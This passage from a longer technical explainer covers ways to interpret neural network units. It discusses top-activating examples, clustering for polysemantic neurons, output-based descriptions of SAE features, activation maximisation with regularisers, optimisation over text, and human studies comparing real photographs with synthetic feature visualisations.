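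MILAN's failure seems to have happened at the description stage, since people described the neuron from its exemplar set and knew about the cupcakes. In other cases, the exemplar set may contain no examples of the second meaning. Suppose 1,000 photographs of dogs activate a unit with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 photographs of cupcakes activate it with a mean of 8 and the same standard deviation. If the activations are normally distributed, the 15th strongest dog is at about 12.2, and the expected number of cupcakes above that level is 0.015. The top 15 will almost certainly all be dogs, even though the average cupcake activates the unit 80% as strongly as the average dog. Sampling from the whole activation range would find the cupcakes, but the description could still leave them out.

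One answer is to sort the examples into groups before describing them:

1. Collect a large set of inputs that activate the unit.
2. Represent each input as a vector, for example by its activations in a late layer of the network.
3. Group the vectors with a clustering algorithm.
4. Describe each group separately.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) grouped the images that most activated a unit and produced a synthetic picture for each group, or "facet", using an average of 15 photographs from the group. Units in the network's fully connected hidden layers tended to respond to a variety of concepts, but for some of these units the method kept producing the same hybrid picture wherever it started, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. PRISM (2025) uses clustering for language models and gives each cluster its own written description.

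Clustering requires choosing how many groups to make. Suppose we place five photographs on a line by similarity, with three dogs at 0, 1 and 2 and two cupcakes at 9 and 10. A common algorithm, k-means, groups examples to minimise the total squared distance from each example to the centre of its group.

| Number of groups | Smallest total squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
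| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 |

The total falls with every extra group, so we can't choose the number of groups by minimising it. Here the total drops a lot from one group to two and only a little afterwards, so two is the obvious choice, but with real data the decline is often gradual. If we fix the number at five for every unit, a plain dog detector will get five descriptions, perhaps of five breeds, and will look polysemantic. If we fix it at two, the descriptions of a unit with three meanings will omit one meaning or merge two.

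Whether a unit has one meaning or several also depends on how we measure similarity. A curled-up puppy and a cupcake can both be round and brown with dark spots. If that appearance activates the unit, the unit has one meaning, and we see two only because we grouped the examples by object. We could test this by writing a description of each group and checking it against the other group's examples. We could also look for round, brown, spotted things that are neither dogs nor cupcakes, and if they activate the unit too, one description is enough.

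Another answer is to change the unit rather than the description method. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), one explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a network spreads its features over several neurons, and researchers can often find a combination of neurons that encodes a single feature. In the dogs and cars example, if the network's own neurons were (d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2, the first would respond to both dogs and cars, but their sum, √2 d, would respond only to dogs. A network may also encode more features than it has neurons, in which case it can't keep all of them fully separate. SAEs try to recover the features anyway. They make multiple meanings less common, but an SAE feature can still combine several subjects.

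### What activates a unit and what the unit does

Top examples don't show how a unit affects the rest of the network, so they can mislead someone who wants to steer a model by raising the unit's activation to change what the model writes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance. When it is active, it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". We could not work this out from either fact alone.

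Two proposed methods describe a feature by its output. The first, **vocabulary projection**, takes the feature's direction, scales it as the model's last step would, and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. An explainer then receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. For example, if we leave out the scaling, a feature might have the direction (2, 1), and the matrix might have the rows (0.9, 0.3) for "war", (0.1, 0.8) for "price" and (−0.5, 0.2) for "tea". The scores are then 2.1, 1.0 and −0.8, so the feature promotes "war" most and suppresses "tea". This method needs no dataset and only one matrix multiplication.

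In **token change**, the program runs the model on 32 short random texts, fixes the feature at a high activation and records which tokens' scores change most. Unlike vocabulary projection, this includes the feature's effects through later layers.

The researchers compared these methods with descriptions from top examples on thousands of SAE features and neurons in four language models. They used two tests:

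- For inputs, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher mean activation.
- For outputs, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model continued three short openings. They did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

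Descriptions from top examples did better than output-based descriptions on the input test but worse on the output test, often by a wide margin (up to 15% to 30%). Giving the explainer both kinds of information worked best overall. For Gemma 2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. But success on the output test reached only about 66% for residual stream features and 45% to 50% for feed-forward layer features.

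For some features, the output methods, which take less computation, described inputs nearly as well as top examples did. When the explainer received the results of both output methods and no activating texts, its descriptions of Gemma 2's residual-stream features scored only 3.5 points lower on the input test than descriptions based on top examples.

Neither test is very strict. A description can pass the first if just one of the five sentences activates the feature and none of the others do. In the second, the competing texts come from random features, so a vague description may be enough to pick out the right set. Fixing a feature at a high value on every token also puts the model in a state it may never reach on its own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy and say both output methods will work poorly on features that are hard to put into words, such as a token's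 position in the text.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

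For about two features in five, the top examples and the output led to roughly the same answer. The share among all features may well be lower, because the sample left out descriptions that had failed a test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. The description with the highest detection or fuzzing score may therefore not be useful for steering.

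### Testing for false positives, misses and causal effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests OpenAI's neuron descriptions for two kinds of error. A false positive is a string that fits the description but does not activate the neuron, and a miss is a string that activates the neuron but does not fit the description.

To look for false positives, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each in a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activate the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each one fit the description. They checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous cases.

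They did this for 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's simulation test. On average, a neuron stayed inactive on 36% of the strings that fit its description (a precision of 0.64), and half of the strings that activated it did not fit the description (a recall of 0.50). One neuron was described as responding to "years, specifically four-digit years", but it activated on 1959 and not on 2003. Another, described as responding to "color-related words", activated on violet and pink but not on magenta.

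The paper explains how such descriptions could have scored so well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the strings that fit the description are false positives. OpenAI's test used five texts with top activations and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the test will almost never reveal the error. Within this group of neurons, the correlation between the old and new scores was −0.1. We should not rely too much on that figure, because all the old scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

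Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should activate on "lasagne" or on "mozzarella". Anyone testing the description has to decide, and the score will partly reflect that choice.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has for the text "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, replacing the activations of whole groups of neurons at once.

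On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the effect. That effect still came from hundreds of neurons together, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

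A description may still be correct when a replacement fails. If many neurons represent the year, the others can still supply 2023 after we change one of them, just as one face in a photograph can keep a unit active when we cover the other. But after a failed replacement, we can't use the description to decide which neuron to edit.

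## Why search for the strongest input by optimisation instead?

Retrieval can only return inputs that somebody has collected, which causes several of the errors described so far. After listing their three difficulties, Erhan and colleagues wrote that they had restricted themselves "needlessly" to the training and test sets, and asked which of all possible inputs would activate the unit most.

### Gradient ascent on the input

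They wrote the question as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(x), over all x with |x| = ρ.

Here h(x) is the unit's activation on input x, with the network's parameters fixed, and x* is the input of norm ρ that gives the highest activation. The norm is fixed because otherwise there may be no maximum, as a linear unit's activation can increase without limit as the input grows. For a linear unit, x* is the unit's filter scaled to norm ρ.

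Deeper units have no such formula, so the program has to search:

1. Fill x with random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient of h with respect to x, which is the direction of change that raises the activation fastest.
3. Take a small step in that direction: x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Rescale x to norm ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Erhan and colleagues named this method activation maximisation. It uses almost the same calculation as training, but changes the input and keeps the network's parameters fixed. The method works on any network with a computable gradient, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses essentially the same update rule sixteen years later. The search may stop at a local maximum, where every small change to the input lowers the activation, although some distant input would activate the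 unit more.

### What Erhan and colleagues found

They tested the method on deep belief networks, which can also generate inputs, and on stacked denoising autoencoders, whose layers learn to restore inputs corrupted with noise. They trained both kinds of network on 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, and on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 × 12 pixels. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting points and set ρ to the average norm of the training examples.

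Most starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, because a third-layer unit is a complicated nonlinear function of the pixels and could easily have many local maxima. Some third-layer patterns in the digit networks looked like imitation digits, while the patterns in the photograph networks included gratings and corners.

They also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit by feeding it to the network and recording the activations of the other units in the layer. Most patterns activated mainly the unit they were made for, but this isn't guaranteed. Nguyen and colleagues write in their 2019 survey that maximising an image classifier's output for "hartebeest" is likely to produce a picture that also strongly activates the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope. Such a picture shows what activates the hartebeest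 output, but not what distinguishes it from the impala output. Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximising aᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) instead, where aᵢ is the unit's activation and the sum runs over the whole layer. This lowers the score of any picture that also activates other units.

Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the range of real images, so the result of the search is not quite a picture. They had no objective measure of quality, but the digit patterns looked worse when they forced the values to stay between 0 and 1.

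They also reported that on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to a single optimum. They suspected the method had worked on digits and tiny patches because those data are simple, and thought it might be unrealistic to expect one simple picture for a higher-layer unit as images grew. A 12 × 12 patch has 144 values, while a colour photograph of 227 × 227 pixels, the size used by many later classifiers, has 154,587.

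Another way to avoid searching a dataset is to fix one unit of the deep belief network at 1 and generate inputs from the network, as described earlier. But someone still has to work out what the samples have in common, as with retrieved examples. With an optimised pattern, the reader instead has to work out which real inputs contain it. Sampling also requires a network that can generate inputs, and on the 20 × 20 patches the samples varied so much that their average was meaningless.

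### Causes and correlates

The main argument for optimisation today comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. They argue that it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Suppose the first number of an input measures how much of a photograph shows a lawn mower, and the second how much shows grass. The unit responds only to the mower, so h(x) = x₁. The dataset has three photographs:

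| Photograph | Mower, x₁ | Grass, x₂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The top two photographs contain plenty of both, so we would probably describe the unit as responding to mowers on grass. We then start the search from photograph A, with a step size of 1 and a norm of √2, the norm of A.

| Step | Mower, x₁ | Grass, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
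| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.22 |
| Limit | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so each step increases only the mower number, and rescaling then shrinks both numbers. The grass disappears because it uses up part of the fixed norm without raising the activation.

If the unit did use the grass, the optimal input would include some. For h(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂, the optimum is (1.26, 0.63), with half as much grass as mower, matching the weights. But the three photographs rank in the same order for both units, so you can't tell the units apart by retrieval alone.

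Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues apply this reasoning to a real classifier in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). The picture they synthesised for its "lawn mower" output contains grass, and they say this should make us more confident that the network has learned to use grass as context.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a clearer example, because the researchers followed it up on real photographs. They synthesised pictures that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the pictures showed branches and trees but no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird. Looking through photographs with this caption would probably have turned up plenty of birds without revealing the problem.

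In the mower example, though, we could have found the answer without optimisation, by removing the grass from photograph A and seeing that the activation stays at 1. These removal tests work on any retrieved example, as long as somebody thinks of removing the right part. The gradient covers all parts at once, and following it can also add things that were not in the example. We can also use optimisation to ask questions that a fixed dataset may not be able to answer, such as how a picture would have to change for a second unit to activate as well.

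### Why unconstrained optimisation produces noise

Plain gradient ascent on the pixels of a photograph-sized image seldom produces anything recognisable. Olah and colleagues describe the result as an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns to which the network nevertheless responds strongly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a naive search still often produces such artefacts.

A unit that depends on two neighbouring pixels shows how this can happen. Let

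h(x) = x₁ + 2|x₁ − x₂|.

The unit responds to a bright first pixel and, more strongly, to any difference between the two. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so suppose the dataset consists of (1, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0.1). The activations are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the top examples are bright, even patches. "Responds to brightness" fairly summarises how the unit behaves on this dataset. Among all inputs with the same norm as the top example, √2, the one that activates the unit most is about (1.18, −0.78), with an activation of 5.1. Such a sharp alternation hardly ever occurs in photographs.

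Both methods correctly identify what activates the unit most, but optimisation considers every possible input, while the top examples come only from inputs that occur. In an image with 150,000 values, many small alternations can add up to a high activation without forming a visible shape.

Olah and colleagues think the noise comes partly from the network's design. Pooling steps, and convolutions that skip positions, create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each step of the search adds some of that pattern to the image. But they say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

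### Every constraint adds an assumption

To get recognisable pictures, researchers add a penalty R for unnatural images and maximise h(x) − R(x). A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For the two-pixel unit, the penalty is c|x₁ − x₂|, where c sets its strength. The table shows how the optimum at norm √2 changes with c.

| Strength c | Optimum | Unit's activation there |
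|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.18, −0.78) | 5.1 |
| 1 | (1.26, −0.63) | 5.1 |
| 2 | (1.41, 0) | 4.2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 |

At c = 3, the search returns exactly the top example from the dataset. The constraint is now strong enough to remove the noise, but it also hides the unit's response to contrast. The calculation doesn't determine the right value of c, so in practice researchers judge by whether the pictures look good.

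Olah and colleagues order the published methods by how strongly they constrain the input, from no constraint to dataset examples. They think weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce inputs that have less to do with how the network behaves in use, while strong constraints give more realistic examples but may reintroduce those correlations.

| Constraint, weakest first | How it works | Main drawback |
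|---|---|---|
| None | Maximises the activation alone | Produces noise |
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Also discourages real edges |
| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step | Favours patterns that survive these particular changes |
| Learned prior | Searches only among images that another network considers realistic | Hard to tell what came from the other network |
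| Dataset examples | Chooses among real images | Includes whatever occurs alongside the cause |

Transformation robustness works because fine noise has to line up with the network's grid of positions to activate the unit, and a shift of a few pixels ruins the alignment. A large shape still activates the unit after such a shift. For most pictures in their article, Olah and colleagues used 2,560 optimisation steps. Before each step, they shifted the image at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also described the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which made broad structure easier to change. They couldn't tell whether describing it this way only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

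A later method, MaCo, takes this approach further by fixing the strength of each wave at the dataset average and searching only over how the waves line up. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that MaCo produces more realistic pictures and works on the largest vision models.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives these constraints a common interpretation. If p(x) is the probability that x occurs as an image, we can read the search as climbing

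log p(unit active | x) + log p(x).

A search without constraints leaves out the second term, so it treats all images as equally likely, including pure noise. A penalty on extreme pixel values corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average image. On this reading, every constraint is an assumption about which images are likely, and any error in that assumption will show in the results. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases.

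These doubts are greatest for learned priors. In the 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues, a generator network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the search changes those numbers instead of the pixels. The images look far more natural than earlier ones, but this could be due to the generator rather than the unit.

To test this, the researchers trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered images into quarters and rearranged them for the first classifier, swapped their colours for the second, and blurred them for the third. The generator had learned from ordinary images, yet the pictures it synthesised for the altered categories came out scrambled, miscoloured or blurred to match. So the generator doesn't force everything to look normal. But these alterations were drastic, and the researchers judged the results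 by eye. The test is weaker evidence on whether a generator that has seen many mowers on lawns would add unneeded grass to a picture of a mower.

The same researchers found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. They chose their settings for image quality, so the pictures they show are not simply the strongest inputs. Image quality also fell when they used the generator on networks with a different design from the one it had learned from.

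Optimisation works for SAE features as well as neurons. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and maximises a single SAE feature, while penalising large pixel values and total variation and applying random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies similar constraints to a network that generates images, and optimises for both raw channels and SAE features from the same layer, so any difference in how understandable the pictures are should come from the SAE.

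### The original difficulties return

Optimisation can remove the three difficulties with retrieval, but only if there is a single optimum and no constraint adds anything to the input. It then gives one input, so there is nothing to count or combine, and everything in that input should be there because it raises the activation.

If different starting points lead to different optima, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. The two-pixel unit has a second local maximum at about (−0.63, 1.26), with an activation of 3.2. Averaging the two maxima cancels most of the contrast, as averaging retrieved inputs can, and the result has an activation of only 1.3 even after we rescale it to norm √2. Keeping only the highest would hide the unit's response to inputs whose second pixel is brighter. Displaying them all again raises the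 question of how many to show.

Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that many units respond to several kinds of input, but searches from different random images often converge to similar results. One kind may be easier to reach from random noise. Getting the same picture from every starting point therefore doesn't show that a unit responds to only one kind of input. Retrieval has an advantage here, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. A dataset can supply varied examples from the whole activation range, while optimisation normally gives one extreme example, or two if we also minimise the activation.

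### Starting from different kinds of real image

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses real images to steer the search towards different optima. To visualise a classifier's output for one category, such as bell peppers, the method takes these steps:

1. Take all the training images in the category, about 1,300.
2. Record each image's 4,096 activations in a late layer, and compress them to two numbers in a way that keeps similar images close together.
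3. Divide the resulting points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average image instead of from random noise.

The results for bell peppers included a single red pepper, several red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater" they included rows of seats inside and the front of the building at night. For each hidden unit, the method starts from the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate it most. Units in the first two layers showed no clearly different kinds of image, and the variety increased from the third layer on.

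The average image influences the search result but doesn't fully determine it. One cluster contained stuffed peppers, but the search turned its average into whole peppers. The network may not respond to the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search produces them from almost any starting image. The first explanation is about what the unit detects and the second is about how the search behaves, and we can't tell from the picture which is right.

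This method also needs a dataset, which optimisation was supposed to make unnecessary. It requires the same choices as retrieval, such as how many top images to use and how many clusters to make. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand and call finding the true number an important open question.

### Rewarding differences between the results

Olah and colleagues propose a way to get variety without a dataset. They optimise several images together and add a term to the objective that rewards them for being different. First, they summarise each image by how its channels activate together in some layer:

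Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j),

where the sum runs over all positions in the image. The table of these values is called a Gram matrix. The diversity term is then

C = − Σₐ Σ_b≠a (Gₐ · G_b) / (|Gₐ| |G_b|),

where a and b run over the images. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

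Suppose a layer has one channel for stripes and one for dots, and we optimise two images. If both contain only stripes, their similarity is 1 and C is −2, because the sum counts each pair twice. If one contains only stripes and the other only dots, C is 0. The position of the stripes within an image doesn't matter, because G sums over all positions.

Now suppose the unit's activation is 10 on stripes and 9 on dots, and we multiply C by a weight w before adding it. Two striped images score 20 − 2w, while a striped and a dotted image together score 19, so the search should show the dots only if w is greater than 0.5. With a lower weight, we would never learn that the unit responds to dots. With a very high weight, the search would accept almost any second image that differed from the first, however weakly it activated the unit.

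For one unit, ordinary optimisation produced a picture with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. For another unit, optimising with the diversity term produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars.

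The diversity term can also cause errors. Olah and colleagues say that it can make unrelated details appear, including eyes, and can separate the results in unnatural ways. We might want their unit for balls to give one picture of footballs and another of golf balls, but the results showed several kinds of ball without separating them that way. If eyes appear in one of four pictures, we can't be sure whether the unit responds to eyes or the diversity term put them there. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two results have to be, and by which measure. Researchers who select varied examples from a dataset have to decide this too.

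### Why text is harder to optimise

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. It does not apply directly to text because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. We can run gradient ascent on those numbers, but the result usually isn't the embedding of any real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small model trained on image captions. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word was only 0.24.

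The word nearest to the optimised embedding may not activate the unit at all. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and "cat", "dog" and "tea" have the embeddings 1, 2 and 4. The unit's activation is 0 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "tea", but it has a narrow peak of 10 at the embedding 2.6. The search finds this peak, and the nearest word is "dog", which produces an activation of 1, less than the 3 produced by "tea".

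Real neurons behave similarly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) optimised an artificial one-word input for each of 924 neurons in BERT and compared it with every word in the model's vocabulary. The artificial inputs had a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the artificial input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

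Baeumel and colleagues conclude that real words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, and that the word that activates a neuron most therefore can't describe what it encodes. The 3% follows from their figures, but the conclusion about description is doubtful. They optimised the input without any constraint, and BERT never receives such inputs in use. The meaningless vector that produced an activation of 42.5 may be the counterpart of an image full of noise. Their comparison also covers only single words, and a neuron may respond to phrases.

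Poerner and colleagues had more success by optimising probabilities. At each position in the text, the program keeps a probability for every word in the vocabulary and gives the network a weighted mixture of their embeddings. Probabilities can change gradually, so gradient ascent works. The program raises the probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1, lowering τ as the search goes on so that each mixture becomes more concentrated. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The program also adds random noise to make it try different words. At the end, it keeps the most probable word at each position.

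The resulting five-word texts activated their units more than the best ones in the model's training captions. For one unit, retrieval returned "finish line at a horse", which had an activation of 9.45. Optimisation produced "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which reached 13.32 (the spelling comes from the model's vocabulary). The optimised text suggests that the unit responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, which the retrieved text didn't suggest.

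Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report that such gradual methods had not succeeded on BERT, and they search among real tokens instead. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 5 × 10⁵³ texts of 12 tokens, far too many to try. Their program uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements at each position, tries some of them one at a time, keeps the best texts and repeats this 300 times.

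Without a constraint, this search produces gibberish, so they maximise

activation − λ × (average surprise per token).

The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives to the next token, so it is low for ordinary text. For one neuron, the text with the highest activation (10.16) was a jumble of letters and symbols that ended in "example,", with an average surprise of 8.16. Another text, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", had an activation of 7.34 and a surprise of 3.48. Under the formula, the jumble scores higher if λ is below about 0.6, and the readable text scores higher if λ is above that. As with images, the result depends on the choice of constraint. Thompson and colleagues therefore run the search with eight values of λ and let the reader choose among the results.

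This neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and similar phrases, including misspellings such as "exmaple" that would be hard to find by retrieval. Optimised texts of ordinary fluency had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the top examples from 500 million tokens. For random directions in the same model, however, retrieval from 100 million tokens gave slightly higher values than optimisation once the researchers excluded optimised texts that were too unlike ordinary writing.

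The search also gets stuck in many more places with text than Erhan and colleagues found with digits, because changing one token often lowers the activation even when changing two together would raise it. Over 60 runs from different random texts, the highest activation for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated kinds of text activate this neuron up to about 5, and the pattern becomes clear only above that level, so a researcher who ran the search once and got 2.4 might well have missed it. One run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 60 runs take more than three hours for one neuron, while a single pass through a dataset finds the top examples for every neuron in the model.

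## Do real examples or synthesised ones explain a unit better?

If synthesised inputs show only what causes a unit to activate, people who study them should predict the unit's behaviour better than people who study real examples. Researchers have tested this with people viewing images and, more recently, with language models reading text. For images, real examples worked better on one task and about equally well on another. For text, which kind of example worked better depended on the test.

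### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate channels of Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the standard version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates the channel. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method and settings, including the diversity term.

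The first experiment tested ten people familiar with such networks on 45 channels. The second tested 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, on 80 channels and varied how many reference images they saw. Guessing would give 50%, and the margins are two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
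| Second | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second | One strongest | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |

Participants in the first experiment did little better than chance without reference images, so both kinds of image helped. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, 92% correct with photographs means they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% correct with synthesised images means they knew it in 64%. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

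Showing nine images of each kind instead of one raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs but only about 7 with synthetic images. Participants were also more accurate with photographs in the two remaining displays, which showed one image of each kind or nine strong images alone. With the standard display, accuracy was nearly the same in both experiments for photographs but ten points lower in the second for synthetic images. The experiments used different people and mostly different channels, so we can't tell whether the people or the channels caused the drop.

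Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. They also compared randomly chosen channels with ones picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret. The picked channels were only slightly easier, and photographs still did better than synthetic images on them. So the advantage of photographs doesn't come from testing synthetic images only on channels that are hard to interpret.

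The averages hide large differences between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another channel it was the other way round. The sample is small, but the second result suggests that a synthetic image can sometimes clarify a unit whose top photographs are confusing.

The task was easy by design, because the correct photograph in the nine-image displays came from around the 100th strongest of 50,000 and the wrong one from the 20 weakest. The results therefore don't measure how well people can predict moderate activations. Participants could also answer correctly by recognising the weak photograph and choosing the other one, so some of the 92% may reflect knowledge of what doesn't activate the channel. Several participants said that the weakly activating references had been important.

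A more serious objection is that the test favours photographs. The strong references and the correct answers all came from the same 110 top-ranked photographs, so people could match them on anything those photographs share. For example, the unit discussed earlier responds to lawn mowers but not to grass. Someone who saw its top photographs and wrongly concluded that it responds to grass would still choose a mower on a lawn over a photograph of a kitchen.

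Borowski and colleagues reply that natural inputs are the right test because we mainly want to explain how units behave on them. They add that supporters of synthetic images claim these show more precisely what a unit responds to, and that this precision should have helped here too. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that the participants knew which part of a photograph caused the response.

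### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends on knowing what causes a channel to activate. For each trial, they made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose which copy they thought activates the channel more.

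Both copies show the same scene, so knowing that a unit responds strongly to pictures of lawns and mowers is no longer enough to answer correctly. The person has to know whether covering the mower or the grass affects the unit more.

The researchers tested 18 channels of Inception V1. They recruited 323 crowdworkers and assigned 50 to each condition of the main comparison. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image.

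| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 68 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

Every kind of reference image did significantly better than none, but there was no significant difference between the kinds. The results make a large advantage for synthetic images unlikely, but a small one is still possible. For example, the difference between 68 ± 4% and 66 ± 3% is 2 points, with a margin of about 5.

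More strikingly, none of the images helped much. Without references, people could do better than chance by guessing that the main object matters. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with the main object less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy where the square hid the more uniform area. People shown nine images made specifically for the unit scored only four or five percentage points higher than these rules, which ignore the unit.

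Carelessness among the crowdworkers probably doesn't explain why the photographs' advantage disappeared. The paper's two first authors did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. The researchers also repeated part of the earlier experiment online and again found that photographs were more helpful, so the switch to crowdworkers doesn't explain it either. It seems more likely that people mainly learn from top photographs what kind of picture activates a unit, which was enough for the first task but not for this one.

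The blurred photographs also give some evidence on whether highlighting helps. Everything in them was blurred except the patch that best preserved the activation. People did no better with them than with ordinary photographs, even though the sharp patch marked the important region. However, the patch was 40% as wide as the image, so it could easily contain both the cause of the activation and something next to it.

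The covering square was the same size, which limits the test in a similar way. The two squares could overlap, and sometimes the difference in activation between the copies was small. Accuracy tended to rise with this difference, so some errors may come from trials where it was small. Covering individual objects, rather than large square areas, might reveal an advantage that this test missed.

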